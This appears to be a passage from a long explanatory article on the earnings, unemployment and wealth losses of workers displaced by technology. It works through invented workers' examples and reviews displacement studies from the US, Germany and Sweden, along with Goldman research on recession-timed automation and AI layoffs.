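Employers may also see a four-month gap on an application and assume that other firms have already turned the person down. If so, Carol's longer search would itself lower her pay, and her typing skills might have little to do with it. Braxton and Taska split their sample at the median of seven weeks out of work. The technology effect was about 3.4% for people who found a job within seven weeks and 3.3% for those who took longer. Suspicion of long gaps can't explain a loss that is just as large among people with short ones. Braxton and Taska conclude that these workers were already falling behind the technology while they still had their old jobs.

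Ruth also lost her employer and her match, and she has a gap on her application too. A rival explanation for Goldman's 3% therefore has to identify something that hurts technology-displaced workers more than other displaced workers. Lost employer premiums might do so if insurance companies pay better than school canteens, and lost matches might do so if typists had been in their jobs longer. Job-market research by Sarah Bana also supports the skills explanation, finding that the difficulties of vulnerable displaced workers depend more on their skills than on what they used to produce. If so, Carol would have had similar trouble as a typist in another industry.

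*Robotization and occupational mobility* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) finds that the chance of moving into a better-paid occupation has fallen sharply since 2000, and attributes part of the fall to industrial robots. Workers who take a lower-paid job may therefore find it harder to move back up a year or two later.

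## Ten years of slower earnings growth

Lichtenberg reports that over a decade, real earnings grew nearly 10 points less for workers displaced by technology than for never-displaced workers, and 5 points less than for other displaced workers. A gap lasting that long would make a 3% pay cut more serious for Carol than one she could make up within two years.

### What ten points cost

Suppose Carol, Ruth and Denise had each started on $50,000, which is closer to a present-day salary, with the same invented growth rates as before.

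| Invented worker | Real pay before | Real pay ten years later | Growth | Behind Denise in year ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denise, never displaced | $50,000 | $60,000 | 20% | – |
| Ruth, displaced from a stable occupation | $50,000 | $57,500 | 15% | $2,500 |
| Carol, technology-displaced | $50,000 | $55,000 | 10% | $5,000 |

Ruth's $2,500 shortfall is the result of an ordinary layoff, and Carol's is twice as large. If the gap widens evenly, Carol earns $500 less than Denise in the first year, $1,000 less in the second and $5,000 less in the tenth. The ten shortfalls add up to $27,500, about 5% of the $555,000 that Denise earns over the decade. Carol earns $13,750 less than Ruth over the same period.

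But Carol's total loss depends on how quickly the gap opens. If she fell $5,000 behind at once and stayed there, she would also finish on $55,000, and she would have lost $50,000 over the ten years. The 3% cut on returning to work suggests a total somewhere in between. If the gap starts at $1,500 and widens evenly to $5,000, she loses $32,500. These totals exclude her four months without a job, which cost her roughly another $16,700.

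The phrase "over the 10 years following a job loss" also leaves unclear whether Mei and Rindels measured growth from the old salary or from the first pay in the new job. The 10 points already include the 3% cut if they started from the old salary, but not if they started from the new pay. In the second case, Carol's pay restarts at $48,500, grows by 10% to $53,350, and ends up $6,650 below Denise's.

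### Losing the next job too

Sor also reports ten years of higher unemployment risk. Lichtenberg's October summary of the research suggests that this risk was higher than other displaced workers', not just higher than Denise's. Neither article gives the size of the difference.

Any new job carries some extra risk, because a laid-off worker starts again at the bottom of the seniority list. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) cites figures for the Pittsburgh area between 1977 and 1987, when the separation rate was 80% among workers with less than a year in their job and 13% among those with four years or more. Those rates include people who quit or retired, but the gap is large enough to show that newer workers are at greater risk. Ruth and Carol both lost their seniority, so this can't explain why Carol's risk stayed higher than Ruth's. Occupational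 downgrading is a more likely explanation, because it moved people like Carol into other routine jobs that technology was also shrinking.

Repeated unemployment could produce part of the earnings gap. Suppose Carol has a 9% chance of becoming unemployed in any given year, Denise has a 4% chance, and each spell of unemployment lasts four months. The extra 5 points of risk lower Carol's average earnings for the year by about 1.7% (0.05 × one third), even if her wage is the same as before. This would contribute to the 10-point gap if Mei and Rindels measured annual earnings, which include the lost months, but not if they measured an hourly or weekly wage. The news stories use both "earnings" and "wages" without specifying which the economists measured.

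### The standard method

Jacobson and colleagues did more than anyone to establish the standard way economists measure a lasting earnings loss. They defined it as the difference between what a displaced worker earned and what she would have earned if she had kept her job indefinitely. Researchers can't observe what she would have earned, so they estimate it from similar people who did keep their jobs. This method is usually called an event study because researchers line workers up by the date of the job loss instead of by the calendar. They group a worker laid off in 1981 and observed in 1984 with one laid off in 1982 and observed in 1985, since both are observed three years after the job loss.

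In common notation, their equation is:

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + βxᵢₜ + Σₖ δₖDᵏᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

- yᵢₜ is what worker *i* earned in quarter *t*.
- αᵢ is a constant for each worker, the "fixed effect." It absorbs everything about her that affects her earnings and doesn't change, whether or not the researchers can see it.
- γₜ is the same for every worker in quarter *t*, and captures booms, slumps and the general growth of earnings.
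- xᵢₜ stands for characteristics that change over time, here age and age squared, which the researchers allowed to work differently for men and women. β is the set of coefficients on them.
- Dᵏᵢₜ equals 1 if worker *i* lost her job *k* quarters before quarter *t*, and 0 otherwise. A negative *k* means that the job loss is still to come.
- δₖ is the effect of displacement on earnings *k* quarters after the job loss, and is the number the researchers want.
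- Σₖ means "add up over every value of *k*," starting in this case 20 quarters before the job loss. At most one of the D terms equals 1 for a given worker in a given quarter, so the sum simply picks out the right δ.
- εᵢₜ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

An example with two workers shows how the equation works. Suppose that five years before the layoff Carol earned $50,000 and Denise earned $52,000, and that five years after it Carol earns $49,000 and Denise $57,000. Carol's pay has fallen by $1,000 while Denise's has risen by $5,000, so the estimated effect is a loss of $6,000 a year. The fixed effects remove the initial $2,000 gap between them. A simple before-and-after comparison of Carol's pay would have put her loss at only $1,000.

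It is not publicly known whether Mei and Rindels used this method, and none of the news stories describes the regression or lists the control variables. The method would suit their comparisons, since they had repeated interviews with the same people and a group that was never displaced. But the results are equally consistent with a simpler method, such as comparing average growth rates adjusted for age and schooling.

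### Pennsylvania, Washington State and Sweden

Jacobson and colleagues applied the method to a 5% sample of Pennsylvania's wage and salary workers. They used quarterly earnings for 1974 to 1986 from employers' unemployment insurance tax reports, and kept people born between 1930 and 1959 who had worked for the same firm since at least 1974. Of these, 9,568 left their firms between 1980 and 1986, and 14,028 stayed. Half of the leavers were 37 or younger, and the median leaver had earned about $23,000 a year in 1987 dollars.

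How much workers lost depended heavily on the state of the firm they left. Where employment had fallen more than 30% below its late-1970s peak, leavers' earnings began to fall about three years before they left and were about $1,000 below the expected level in their last quarter at the firm. Six years after leaving, they still earned $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a gap equal to 25% of their old earnings, and there was little sign of recovery after the third year. For people who left healthier firms, the losses were only half as large and earnings recovered within three to five years, although many of these people had probably quit rather than been laid off.

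Changing sectors made the loss larger. Manufacturing workers who left manufacturing earned 38% less than expected, compared with 18% to 20% less for those who found another factory job. Even workers who stayed in manufacturing could therefore expect a large and lasting loss.

Lachowska and colleagues used similar records from Washington State, where employers also have to report hours. They studied people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 2008 and 2010 after at least six years with one employer. Their main sample had 3,032 displaced workers and 13,290 comparison workers. In the 2017 draft, displaced workers earned 16% less than the comparison group after five years. Their hourly pay dropped at the layoff and hardly recovered, while their total earnings partly recovered as they got their hours back. In the version published in 2020, Lachowska and colleagues attribute the losses mainly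 to lower hourly wages.

The Washington estimate is closer than Pennsylvania's to other researchers' findings, including Davis and von Wachter's national figures for 1980 to 2005. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* (Couch and Placzek, 2010) estimated that displaced workers in Connecticut lost more than 30% of their earnings at first and up to 15% six years later. Couch and Placzek attributed Pennsylvania's larger losses to the unusually high share of unemployment insurance claimants in its sample, since claimants bore most of the losses in both states.

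None of these studies is about technology. Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, come closer to the April study's subject, but they followed a different group of people. They started with Swedes who were working in 1985 and used American government handbooks to identify occupations that would later shrink by at least 25%. They then totaled each person's earnings from 1986 to 2013, whether the person stayed in the occupation, left early for something better, or retired. Workers who began in a declining occupation earned about 5% less in total than people with similar characteristics in other occupations, and about 2% less than similar people in similar occupations and industries. The losses were broadly similar when Edin and colleagues used three separate methods to isolate declines linked to technology.

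Losses varied within occupations. People who had been in the lowest-paid third of their occupation in 1985 lost 8% to 11%, although the simplest economic model predicts that the best workers lose the most. Edin and colleagues illustrate that model with typists who can become cashiers. The worst typists lose little because they were probably mediocre at both jobs, while the best typists give up a real advantage. The model is wrong because it assumes that workers can change jobs without difficulty. If weaker workers take longer to find a new occupation, or are the ones who get laid off, they lose the most. Carol, who earned a decent wage because she typed quickly, might have done better in Sweden than the slowest typist in her pool.

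| Study | Whose earnings | Compared with | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and Rindels, US surveys | People displaced from technology-disrupted occupations | Never-displaced people | Growth nearly 10 points lower over ten years |
| Jacobson and colleagues, Pennsylvania | Long-serving workers who left sharply shrinking firms, 1980–86 | Workers who stayed with their firms | 25% a year, six years on |
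| Lachowska and colleagues, Washington State | Long-serving workers displaced in mass layoffs, 2008–10 | Workers who stayed with their employers until the end of 2014 | 16% a year, five years on |
| Edin and colleagues, Sweden | Everyone who worked in a declining occupation in 1985 | Similar people in other occupations | 2–5% of all earnings, 1986–2013 |

The last column mixes shortfalls in growth, in one year's pay and in total pay. In the $50,000 example, Carol earns 8.3% less than Denise in the tenth year and Ruth earns 4.2% less. Long-serving workers in Pennsylvania, most of whom had probably not lost their jobs to new machines, lost a share of their pay about six times as large as Ruth's. So the Goldman figures are low compared with other findings in this research, even though headlines presented them as alarming.

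In Pennsylvania and Washington, most of the earnings loss had appeared by the first year after the layoff, and earnings then stayed down or partly recovered. Mei and Rindels instead found a small loss when workers returned to work and a larger one after ten years, which suggests that the gap widens.

### Why the estimates differ

Length of service is probably the biggest reason. Everybody in the Pennsylvania and Washington samples had spent at least six years with one employer. Such workers' pay often depends on knowing that employer's products, machines and people, and they lose the benefit of that knowledge as soon as they leave. Most people in their late twenties have much less of it to lose, but they would normally be getting raises and moving to better jobs. A layoff can reduce their pay only slightly at first, then leave them without a promotion they would have had five years later.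 Mei and Rindels' surveys included many people at that stage, so it makes sense that the gap starts small and grows.

Age by itself seems to matter less. In the published version of the Pennsylvania study, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) report that losses depended only slightly on age and sex. Everyone in that sample had long service, so the young workers stood to lose as much by leaving their employer as many of the older ones. In the April study, workers with less time in the lost job did better, which is consistent with this.

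Mass layoffs also push the estimates up. A firm that lays off a third of its staff puts hundreds of people with similar skills on the local job market in the same month. An occupation can instead shrink through retirements and unfilled jobs, which is one explanation Edin and colleagues give for the small Swedish losses. The surveys behind the April study include people laid off individually from otherwise healthy firms, who generally have an easier time.

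Researchers also have to decide whether to include people who stop working altogether. Suppose ten workers on $50,000 lose their jobs, eight go back to work at $45,000, and two never work again. The average loss among the eight is 10%. Counting the other two as earning nothing lowers average pay for all ten to $36,000, a loss of 28%.

This was a problem in Pennsylvania, where about 20% of the long-serving workers who left their firms never again had earnings in the state's records. Some were unemployed, but others had retired, become self-employed or moved to Ohio, and the records didn't show which. Jacobson and colleagues therefore included only workers with some earnings in each calendar year, which excluded people who never found another job along with those who had moved away. Lachowska and colleagues applied the same rule in their main estimates. Survey interviewers follow people across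 state lines and can ask whether they are working, so Mei and Rindels could have included years of zero earnings. But if they calculated percentage growth for each person, someone with no earnings at the start would have no growth rate, and someone with none at the end would have a growth rate of minus 100%. How they handled such people could change the 10-point figure a good deal.

Jacobson and colleagues thought that surveys understated the losses even when workers remembered their pay correctly. Displaced workers' earnings have already fallen in the year before the layoff, because of temporary layoffs and possibly shorter hours, so a researcher who knows only that year's pay will underestimate the loss. In the Pennsylvania data, this mistake would have cut the estimate nearly in half.

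That criticism applies to the Displaced Worker Survey, but less to the National Longitudinal Surveys, where interviewers have usually recorded several years of pay before the layoff. It would still apply to the April study if Mei and Rindels used the last year before the job loss as their starting point. The type of record may not matter much, since Couch and Placzek's payroll estimates for Connecticut were similar to those from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, another long-running household survey.

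The choice of comparison group has a smaller effect. Lachowska and colleagues included only comparison workers who stayed with the same employer until the end of 2014, which excluded anyone who lost or left that job before then. When they dropped this requirement, the estimated losses became somewhat smaller. Carol's 10 points may be slightly too high for the same reason, if Denise's group includes only people who were never laid off.

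### Were displaced workers already falling behind?

The main objection to every study of displaced workers is that employers don't choose whom to lay off at random. If an insurance company cuts half of its typing pool and keeps the fastest typists, the slower ones will earn less in later years partly because they are slower. Someone who compares the two groups will blame the layoff for a gap that would partly have appeared anyway.

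The fixed effect αᵢ accounts for constant differences in pay, such as Carol always earning $2,000 less than Denise. It can't correct for Carol's pay also growing more slowly, which would have widened the gap even without a layoff. Jacobson and colleagues therefore ran a second version of the equation with one more term, ωᵢt, which gives each worker her own rate of earnings growth (ωᵢ) over time (t). If employers had been laying off people whose pay was growing slowly, this term should have made the estimated loss smaller, but the estimate came out slightly larger.

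They also checked earnings well before the layoff, when displacement should have had no effect. The simpler equation showed small differences five years before it, but these disappeared once the equation allowed each worker a separate growth rate. In another check, they concentrated on firms that closed or shed a large part of their workforce, because a firm that shuts a whole plant isn't picking out its worst workers.

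A temporary problem before the layoff is also unlikely to explain a loss that lasts six years. Suppose a firm lays off a man whose earnings were low because he had been ill. He would probably have recovered, so his low earnings before the layoff are a poor guide to his prospects. Jacobson and colleagues point out that if such problems produced the results, the false effect would fade after the layoff about as quickly as it had built up before it. They found no effect more than three or four years before the layoff, so a false effect should have disappeared within about four years after it, but the loss lasted longer.

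Couch and Placzek got similar results in Connecticut whether they used fixed effects, allowed for individual growth rates, or matched displaced workers with similar people who kept their jobs. So for long-serving workers in mass layoffs, most of the measured loss does seem to come from losing the job.

It is harder to judge how much of that answer applies to the April study. As far as the press reports show, Mei and Rindels did not limit their displaced group to people who lost jobs in mass layoffs, so it probably includes more people whom an employer singled out. The comparison with Ruth helps because her employer chose her too. If weak performers are about as common among laid-off cooks as among laid-off typists, their effect cancels out of the 5-point gap but remains in the 10-point gap.

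But some of the 5-point gap may reflect differences between occupations that have nothing to do with technology. Typists' and cooks' pay might have grown at different rates even if nobody had invented the word processor. Edin and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. After they controlled for sex, age, education, income and location, Swedes in declining occupations had similar cognitive and non-cognitive skills to everyone else, similar parents and similar earnings before 1985. The estimated earnings loss was 5%, but it fell to 2% when they also compared similar occupations. If the April study's gap shrank in the same proportion, it would be 2 points.

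That reading is pessimistic, because comparing similar occupations can also hide part of the real effect. File clerks are a close match for typists, but computers were hurting file clerks too. Comparing the two groups would therefore show almost no loss for typists.

The gap can also overstate how much Carol lost in absolute terms. Edin and colleagues note that workers in other occupations probably gained from the new technology, because some of them used it and because higher incomes raised demand for what they produced. They therefore treat their estimates as an upper limit on what workers in declining occupations lost. If Denise is a manager whose word processor made her more productive, part of her 20% earnings growth comes from the same technology that replaced Carol. Without it, Denise's earnings might have grown by only 18%.

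Even a perfect match between the two women would not show how Carol's pay would have grown if the typing pool had survived. Workers who kept their jobs in Pennsylvania's shrinking firms also fell behind other workers after the layoffs. Jacobson and colleagues' estimate of the loss dropped by about 20%, from $1,500 a quarter to $1,200, when they compared displaced workers with former colleagues instead of with stayers across the state. Typists who kept their jobs after 1994 may also have fallen behind, because an employer who needs fewer typists has little reason to give them raises. If their pay grew by 13% over the decade, the layoff itself cost Carol 3 of the 10 points she lost, and she would have lost the other 7 even if she had kept her job as a typist.

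## Why losing the job in a recession is worse

Mei and Rindels found that a recession widens the gap between technology-displaced workers and other displaced workers. Lichtenberg reports that the gap grows by about three weeks of unemployment, about five percentage points in the risk of becoming unemployed again, and about five points in the risk of leaving the labour force, which means neither working nor looking for work. Wallace gives only the first two figures.

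In a recession, the three weeks add to the extra month that technology-displaced workers already spend searching, so Carol searches about seven weeks longer than Ruth. The true gap may be slightly smaller, because the month is presumably an average that already includes recessions. If a quarter of the layoffs happened in recessions, the gap would be about three and a half weeks in normal times and six and a half in a recession.

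Ruth also has a harder time in a recession, and the gap between the two women doesn't show that. Her search might take 13 weeks in a normal year and 22 in a recession.

| Invented worker | Weeks of searching, normal year | Weeks of searching, recession |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, displaced from a stable occupation | 13 | 22 |
| Carol, technology-displaced | 17 | 29 |
| Gap | 4 | 7 |

The recession adds 12 weeks to Carol's job search. It adds nine for everyone laid off, and only the other three correspond to Goldman's finding. Anyone who takes "three more weeks" as the full effect of losing a job to technology in a recession will badly underestimate it.

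The five-point figures are harder to interpret because neither article gives the starting level. A rise from 5% to 10% would double a worker's risk, while a rise from 40% to 45% would increase it by only an eighth. No published figure shows how much a recession adds to the pay gap either. In Wallace's story, Mei and Rindels mention only "substantially larger effects when job losses coincide with a recession". The estimates probably also have wide margins of error, because technology-displaced workers are already a small group and only a small part of them lost their jobs in a downturn.

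### When firms cut routine jobs

Two claims about recessions are easy to confuse, though either could be true without the other. Suppose technology eliminates 100 typing jobs in Carol's city over ten years. The first claim is that most of those jobs disappear in the two years when the economy is shrinking. The second is that a typist who loses her job in one of those two years suffers more than if she had lost it in a good year.

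The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* that nearly all the fall in US routine employment since the 1980s happened in economic downturns. The routine jobs did not return when output recovered, and they argued that this explains why total employment was so slow to recover after recent recessions.

*Labor Market Polarization Over the Business Cycle* (Foote and Ryan, 2015) poses the main challenge. It found that employment in middle-skill occupations, which include most routine jobs, has always risen and fallen more with the economy than employment in other occupations, partly because volatile industries employ so many middle-skill workers. A factory lays off machine operators when orders drop, whether or not it has bought new machines.

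Steady automation can look as though it happens only in recessions. Suppose technology eliminates 1% of routine jobs every year, in good times and bad. A recession eliminates another 6% in a single year, and those jobs come back at 1% a year over the next six. Routine employment falls by 7% in the recession year, then stays flat because the jobs that return each year offset the jobs lost to automation. The 7% lost to automation over the seven years therefore seems to disappear entirely in the recession, although firms automated at the same pace throughout.

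To show that recessions speed up automation, researchers need evidence about technology as well as job counts. In *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, Hershbein and Kahn looked for it by comparing job advertisements in metropolitan areas that the 2007–2009 recession hit hard with those in areas it hit less. Employers' skill requirements rose more in the hard-hit areas, and the difference lasted until at least the end of 2015. If technology had been spreading at the same pace everywhere, the requirements should have risen about equally in both.

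Choosier hiring during the recession doesn't seem to fully explain why job requirements rose. A firm with 200 applicants for one clerk's job might ask for a degree and spreadsheet experience without having changed the work, but it should become less choosy as unemployment falls. Requirements were still elevated at the end of 2015, when US unemployment was back to about 5%. Hershbein and Kahn also found that requirements rose along with capital investment, both across areas and across firms, and a firm that is only being choosy has no reason to buy more equipment. The effect was strongest in routine office occupations, where relative wages rose too, although a glut of applicants would normally push wages down.

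It is less clear how the change happened. According to Dutta, who summarised the paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Hershbein and Kahn don't commit to one explanation but favour the idea that recessions close less productive firms while more modern ones survive. Another possibility is that firms use the recession to reorganise. The distinction matters little to Carol, who loses her job whether her employer buys word processors or closes and leaves its customers to a rival that already has them.

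The claim about timing is therefore plausible, but the direct evidence on technology comes from a single, unusually deep recession. If the claim is right, it may also explain Goldman's three weeks. In the Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?*, Hershbein and Kahn point out that when changes are concentrated in recessions, many workers' skills can lose value at once. If the insurers in Carol's city closed their typing pools one by one over ten years, each group of typists would compete mostly among themselves for the remaining typing jobs. If the pools all closed in the same winter, every typist in the city would be looking for work at the same time. Laid-off cooks also face more competition in a recession, but demand for their skills recovers afterward.

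Foote and Ryan's results suggest why some of these workers stop looking for work. Unemployed middle-skill workers seem to have few attractive or feasible options outside their own kind of work, and the loss of middle-skill jobs explains part of the decades-long decline in the share of men working or looking for work. This fits Goldman's finding on workers leaving the labour force.

### The same layoff in a good year and a bad one

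The evidence on the cost of losing a job is stronger. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used US Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. Its main sample was men aged 50 or younger who had spent at least three years with an employer of 50 or more people and then left in a mass layoff. Davis and von Wachter counted years without earnings as zero, so the estimates include people who never worked again.

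For each year from 1980 to 2005, they estimated how far the earnings of men displaced around that year fell below those of similar men who kept their jobs. They then added up 20 years of losses, giving later years less weight:

present value of the loss = Σₛ Lₛ / 1.05ˢ⁻¹, for s = 1 to 20

Here Lₛ is the loss in year *s*, where year 1 is the year of the layoff. A loss of $5,000 counts in full in the first year but as only about $3,070 in the eleventh, because money now is worth more than money later. Many of the men had been displaced too recently to have 20 years of data, so Davis and von Wachter projected the losses after the tenth year, assuming the losses shrank at the same rate for everyone.

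The table gives each loss in years of pre-layoff earnings and, in brackets, as a share of what the workers would otherwise have earned.

| Workers displaced in mass layoffs | In an expansion | In a recession |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 50 or younger | 1.6 years (11.0%) | 2.5 years (18.6%) |
| Women aged 21–50 | 1.3 years (9.5%) | 3.3 years (20.6%) |
| Men aged 21–30 | 1.7 years (7.8%) | 4.0 years (22.0%) |
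| Men aged 41–50* | 1.7 years (15.1%) | 2.2 years (21.9%) |

*Over 15 years instead of 20.

For a woman like Carol, earning $50,000, these averages mean a loss of about $65,000 if she is laid off in an expansion and $165,000 if she is laid off in a recession. Young men's recession loss of four years' pay looks alarming partly because their pay was still low when they lost their jobs. As a share of future earnings, it is about the same as the loss for men in their forties. Young men differ in how little they lose when they are laid off in an expansion.

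In the main sample, men displaced in recessions earned 39% less than expected in the first year, compared with 25% less for men displaced in expansions. Ten to twenty years later, the recession group still earned 15% to 20% less than expected, compared with about 10% less for the expansion group. The two groups recovered at a similar pace, but the recession group started from a much lower point.

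News stories often quote more dramatic figures from the same paper, which put the loss at 1.4 years of earnings when unemployment is below 6% and 2.8 years when it is above 8%. Only about two of the 26 years fall in the second category, essentially 1982 and 1983, so the 2.8 figure describes one very bad recession. Across all years, the unemployment rate explains only about a quarter of the variation in losses. But once Davis and von Wachter accounted for unemployment, an official recession made no clear difference. Losing a job during a slow recovery, while unemployment is still high, may cost about as much as losing it in the recession itself.

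Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining (2022), in *The Costs of Job Displacement over the Business Cycle and Its Sources*, found much the same in Germany, despite its more generous safety net. Displaced West German men's short-term earnings loss was 13% at the best point of the business cycle and 25% at the worst. The German records also include daily wages, which the US Social Security data lack. Displaced men's daily wages fell by about 7% on average, but by about 13% if they lost their jobs in a year when unemployment rose by two percentage points. So people who lose their jobs in a recession earn less partly because their new jobs pay less per day, and not only because they spend longer out of work.

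### Are recession layoffs hitting different people?

All these comparisons are between people who lost jobs in bad years and people who lost jobs in good years. If the two groups differ in other ways, the recession might have done more or less harm than it seems.

In a good year, an insurance company might lay off only its slowest typist, while in a bad year it closes the whole typing pool, including typists any employer would want. Workers laid off in recessions would then be better on average, and comparing them with workers laid off in good years would understate the harm of losing a job in a recession. The comparison could also overstate the harm, because recession layoffs might include more long-serving workers at high-paying firms, who have more to lose in any layoff. Average losses would then be higher in recessions even if the timing made no individual worker worse off.

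Schmieder and colleagues tested this directly. They matched each displaced man with a similar man who had not been displaced, and subtracted the second man's wage change from the first's to get an individual estimate of the loss. Then they estimated an equation of this form:

wage change relative to the match = β × (change in the unemployment rate) + controls + error

The coefficient β was about −0.03, meaning that wages fell by about 3% more for each percentage point that unemployment rose. The controls were each man's earning power before the layoff, his length of service, his work experience and how well his old employer paid. If losses were larger in recessions only because different people lost their jobs, adding these controls should have moved β towards zero, but it barely changed. The published version, Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining (2023), likewise concludes that changes in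 who loses a job, and at which firms, explain little of the difference in losses between good years and bad.

Davis and von Wachter report a check, for the United States, on whether employers' choices of whom to lay off explain the losses. It compares everyone at firms that had mass layoffs with everyone at firms that did not, so it no longer matters whom each employer picked. The losses were very similar to those found by comparing laid-off workers with others. Employers' choices are therefore unlikely to explain the average loss, though the check doesn't separately test whether those choices change in recessions.

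These tests cover workers with at least three years' service at employers with at least 50 people. Schmieder and colleagues say this may be why they saw so little change in who was displaced. Goldman's surveys also include workers with less service and smaller firms, where selection might be stronger. The makeup of Carol's group could also change. If it contains mostly clerks in good years but many machine operators in recessions, the three extra weeks might be partly due to a collapse in factory orders. Mei and Rindels may have corrected for this, but none of the news stories mentions it.

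### Worse employers

To explain the penalty, Schmieder and colleagues then accounted for the change in how well each man's employer paid, and β fell by about half. In recessions, displaced workers more often ended up at firms that pay less for the same kind of worker. The average gap between jobs also doubled in recessions, from a little over two months in good times, and workers with longer gaps tended to end up at lower-paying employers.

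Changes of occupation also became about a third more common in recessions, but they explained little of the extra loss. This makes it hard to extend Goldman's main explanation, occupational downgrading, to its recession results. Downgrading may explain why Carol does worse than Ruth in any year, while bad employers and long searches explain why both do worse in a recession. Neither finding explains why the gap between them should widen, which seems better explained by many typists suddenly looking for work at once.

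Moving to a lower-paying employer may also matter less in the United States. It accounted for about 75% of the average wage loss in Germany, but only 17% in the Washington State study by Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury. Part of the difference arises because fewer of the displaced Germans came from low-paying firms. When Schmieder and colleagues adjusted the German data to match Washington's mix of job moves, the German share fell to about half.

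### Automation layoffs that wait for a downturn

On 22 October 2026, Joseph Briggs, an economist on Goldman's global team, applied the claim about timing to AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports Briggs's finding that firms have usually waited until the economy weakened to automate work and cut staff costs. Briggs's main chart shows that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerk, secretary, machine operator and mechanic, held steady in expansions, dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and didn't climb back.

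Mei had made a similar argument a year earlier with David Mericle, also of Goldman. They thought the full effect of AI on jobs might not appear until the next recession, because companies use recessions to restructure (Fortune, 2025).

Foote and Ryan's objection applies to Briggs's chart as much as to Jaimovich and Siu's work, since steady automation and ordinary recessions would together produce the same steps. But Briggs also found that, across industries, a 1% rise in productivity from new technology temporarily raised unemployment by 0.3 to 0.4 points, according to Zhao, and by another 0.1 to 0.2 points when unemployment was already rising in the wider economy. Across the 25 occupations on Goldman's October list, Briggs found that employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each point that national unemployment rose.

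That second result needs a benchmark, because almost every occupation shrinks in a recession. If unemployment rises from 4% to 5% and the labour force stays the same size, total employment falls by about 1%. The 4% fall in the disrupted occupations is well above that, as you would expect if firms automate faster in bad times. But occupations in volatile industries can also lose far more than 1% of their jobs without any new technology, so a better benchmark would be equally volatile occupations that technology did not disrupt.

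If Briggs is right about the timing, workers displaced by technology lose more on average than they would if their layoffs were spread evenly over the years. If technology displaces 100 men and their layoffs are spread evenly, about 12 fall in recessions, and the average loss is 1.7 years of earnings, based on Davis and von Wachter's figures for men. If 80 fall in recessions, the average loss is 2.3 years, over a third more for the same number of jobs lost.

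Zhao reports that only 23% of US establishments use AI in any of their regular work, and that Goldman expects most of the productivity gains to come later. If that share reached 60% before the next recession, many more firms would know which tasks they could hand to AI, and they would face pressure to cut costs at the same time. The low level of AI layoffs in late 2026 would then be a poor guide to AI layoffs in that recession. Briggs adds that such layoffs could deepen the recession, since people who lose their jobs spend less, which leads other firms to cut staff too.

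A long expansion could instead reduce the damage. Firms that adopt AI while business is good can often shrink a department by not replacing people who leave, and anyone they lay off is looking for work while other employers are hiring. A recession might also lead some firms to cut spending on AI, although Hershbein and Kahn's finding on investment suggests that many firms in hard-hit areas did the opposite last time. How much AI costs displaced workers could therefore depend heavily on how many of the job cuts come before the next recession.

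## Effects on wealth, home ownership and marriage

Mei and Rindels also looked at life outside work for people who lost their jobs to technology between the ages of 25 and 35, when many Americans first marry and buy a home. Lichtenberg reports that these people built up less wealth, largely because they bought homes later. They were also less likely to be married at any given age than people who had never been displaced. Wallace also reports "delayed household formation," which could mean marrying later, moving in with a partner later or living with parents longer.

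Neither story gives a figure for any of these effects, so the displaced workers could have been anywhere from one to ten percentage points less likely to be married, for example. A very small effect would have been hard to detect because the group was probably small. If about 60% of 300 workers were married at a given age, chance alone could move that share by five or six points in either direction.

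The marriage result compares workers who lost a job to technology with workers who never lost a job, so workers who lost a job for another reason may have been just as unlikely to be married. For wealth and home buying, the news stories don't name a comparison group. Nothing published shows that losing a job to technology delays marriage or a house purchase any more than losing it for another reason.

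### From a layoff to a later house purchase

Suppose Carol, Ruth and Denise are all 30 and earn $50,000 a year. Each has saved $20,000, enough for a 10% deposit on a $200,000 house. Denise buys one. Carol is about to do the same when she loses her job and spends four months looking for another. Her living costs are $3,000 a month and unemployment benefits cover half of that, so she uses $6,000 of her savings.

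She saves nothing more that year. Her new job pays 3% less, which cuts what she can save from $3,700 a year to $2,500. House prices rise by 3% a year, and so does the deposit she needs. At 34 she has $21,500 but needs about $22,500. At 35 she has $24,000 and needs about $23,200, so she buys.

Ruth is out of work for three months, spends $4,500 and returns to her old pay. She can buy a house at 33. The table shows each woman's home equity at 45 (the value of the house minus what she still owes on it), assuming all three took 30-year loans at 6%.

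| Invented worker | Age at purchase | Price paid | Home equity at 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denise, never displaced | 30 | $200,000 | $184,000 |
| Ruth, displaced from a stable occupation | 33 | $219,000 | $156,000 |
| Carol, technology-displaced | 35 | $232,000 | $137,000 |

Carol ends up $47,000 behind Denise, although she spent only $6,000 of her savings and took a pay cut of $1,500 a year. Because she bought her home five years later, she has had less time to pay off a loan and missed five years of rising home prices. If prices had stayed flat, the gap would be about $23,000. Ruth, who had an ordinary layoff, is $28,000 behind Denise, which is more than half of Carol's gap.

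The example leaves out mortgage lenders, which in the US usually look at about two years of work history, ask about gaps and limit monthly debt payments to a share of income. A new job in the same line of work is rarely a problem, but Carol has a four-month gap, a new occupation and lower pay. A second layoff would set her back again. She may also not want a 30-year loan if she suspects the mail room will close next. These obstacles help explain how a layoff could have a lasting effect on wealth even among younger workers, whose earnings losses were smaller.

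The cost of waiting depends heavily on house prices. The younger survey cohort turned 25 between 2005 and 2009, and US house prices peaked in 2006 before falling by roughly a quarter. If prices had fallen that much in the example, Denise would have owed about $167,000 after five years on a house worth $150,000, while Carol could have bought a similar one for $150,000. Some people in the study may therefore have been lucky that a layoff delayed their purchase.

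The phrase "largely because" may also overstate the role of housing. Many middle-income Americans keep most of their savings in their home, so anything that reduces their saving will also reduce their housing wealth. If Carol had rented all her life and bought shares instead, she would still have had less to invest than Denise. The marriage result could also contribute, because couples with two incomes can usually buy sooner. If Mei and Rindels measured household wealth, a married person's total would also include the spouse's savings.

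### Marrying later or not at all

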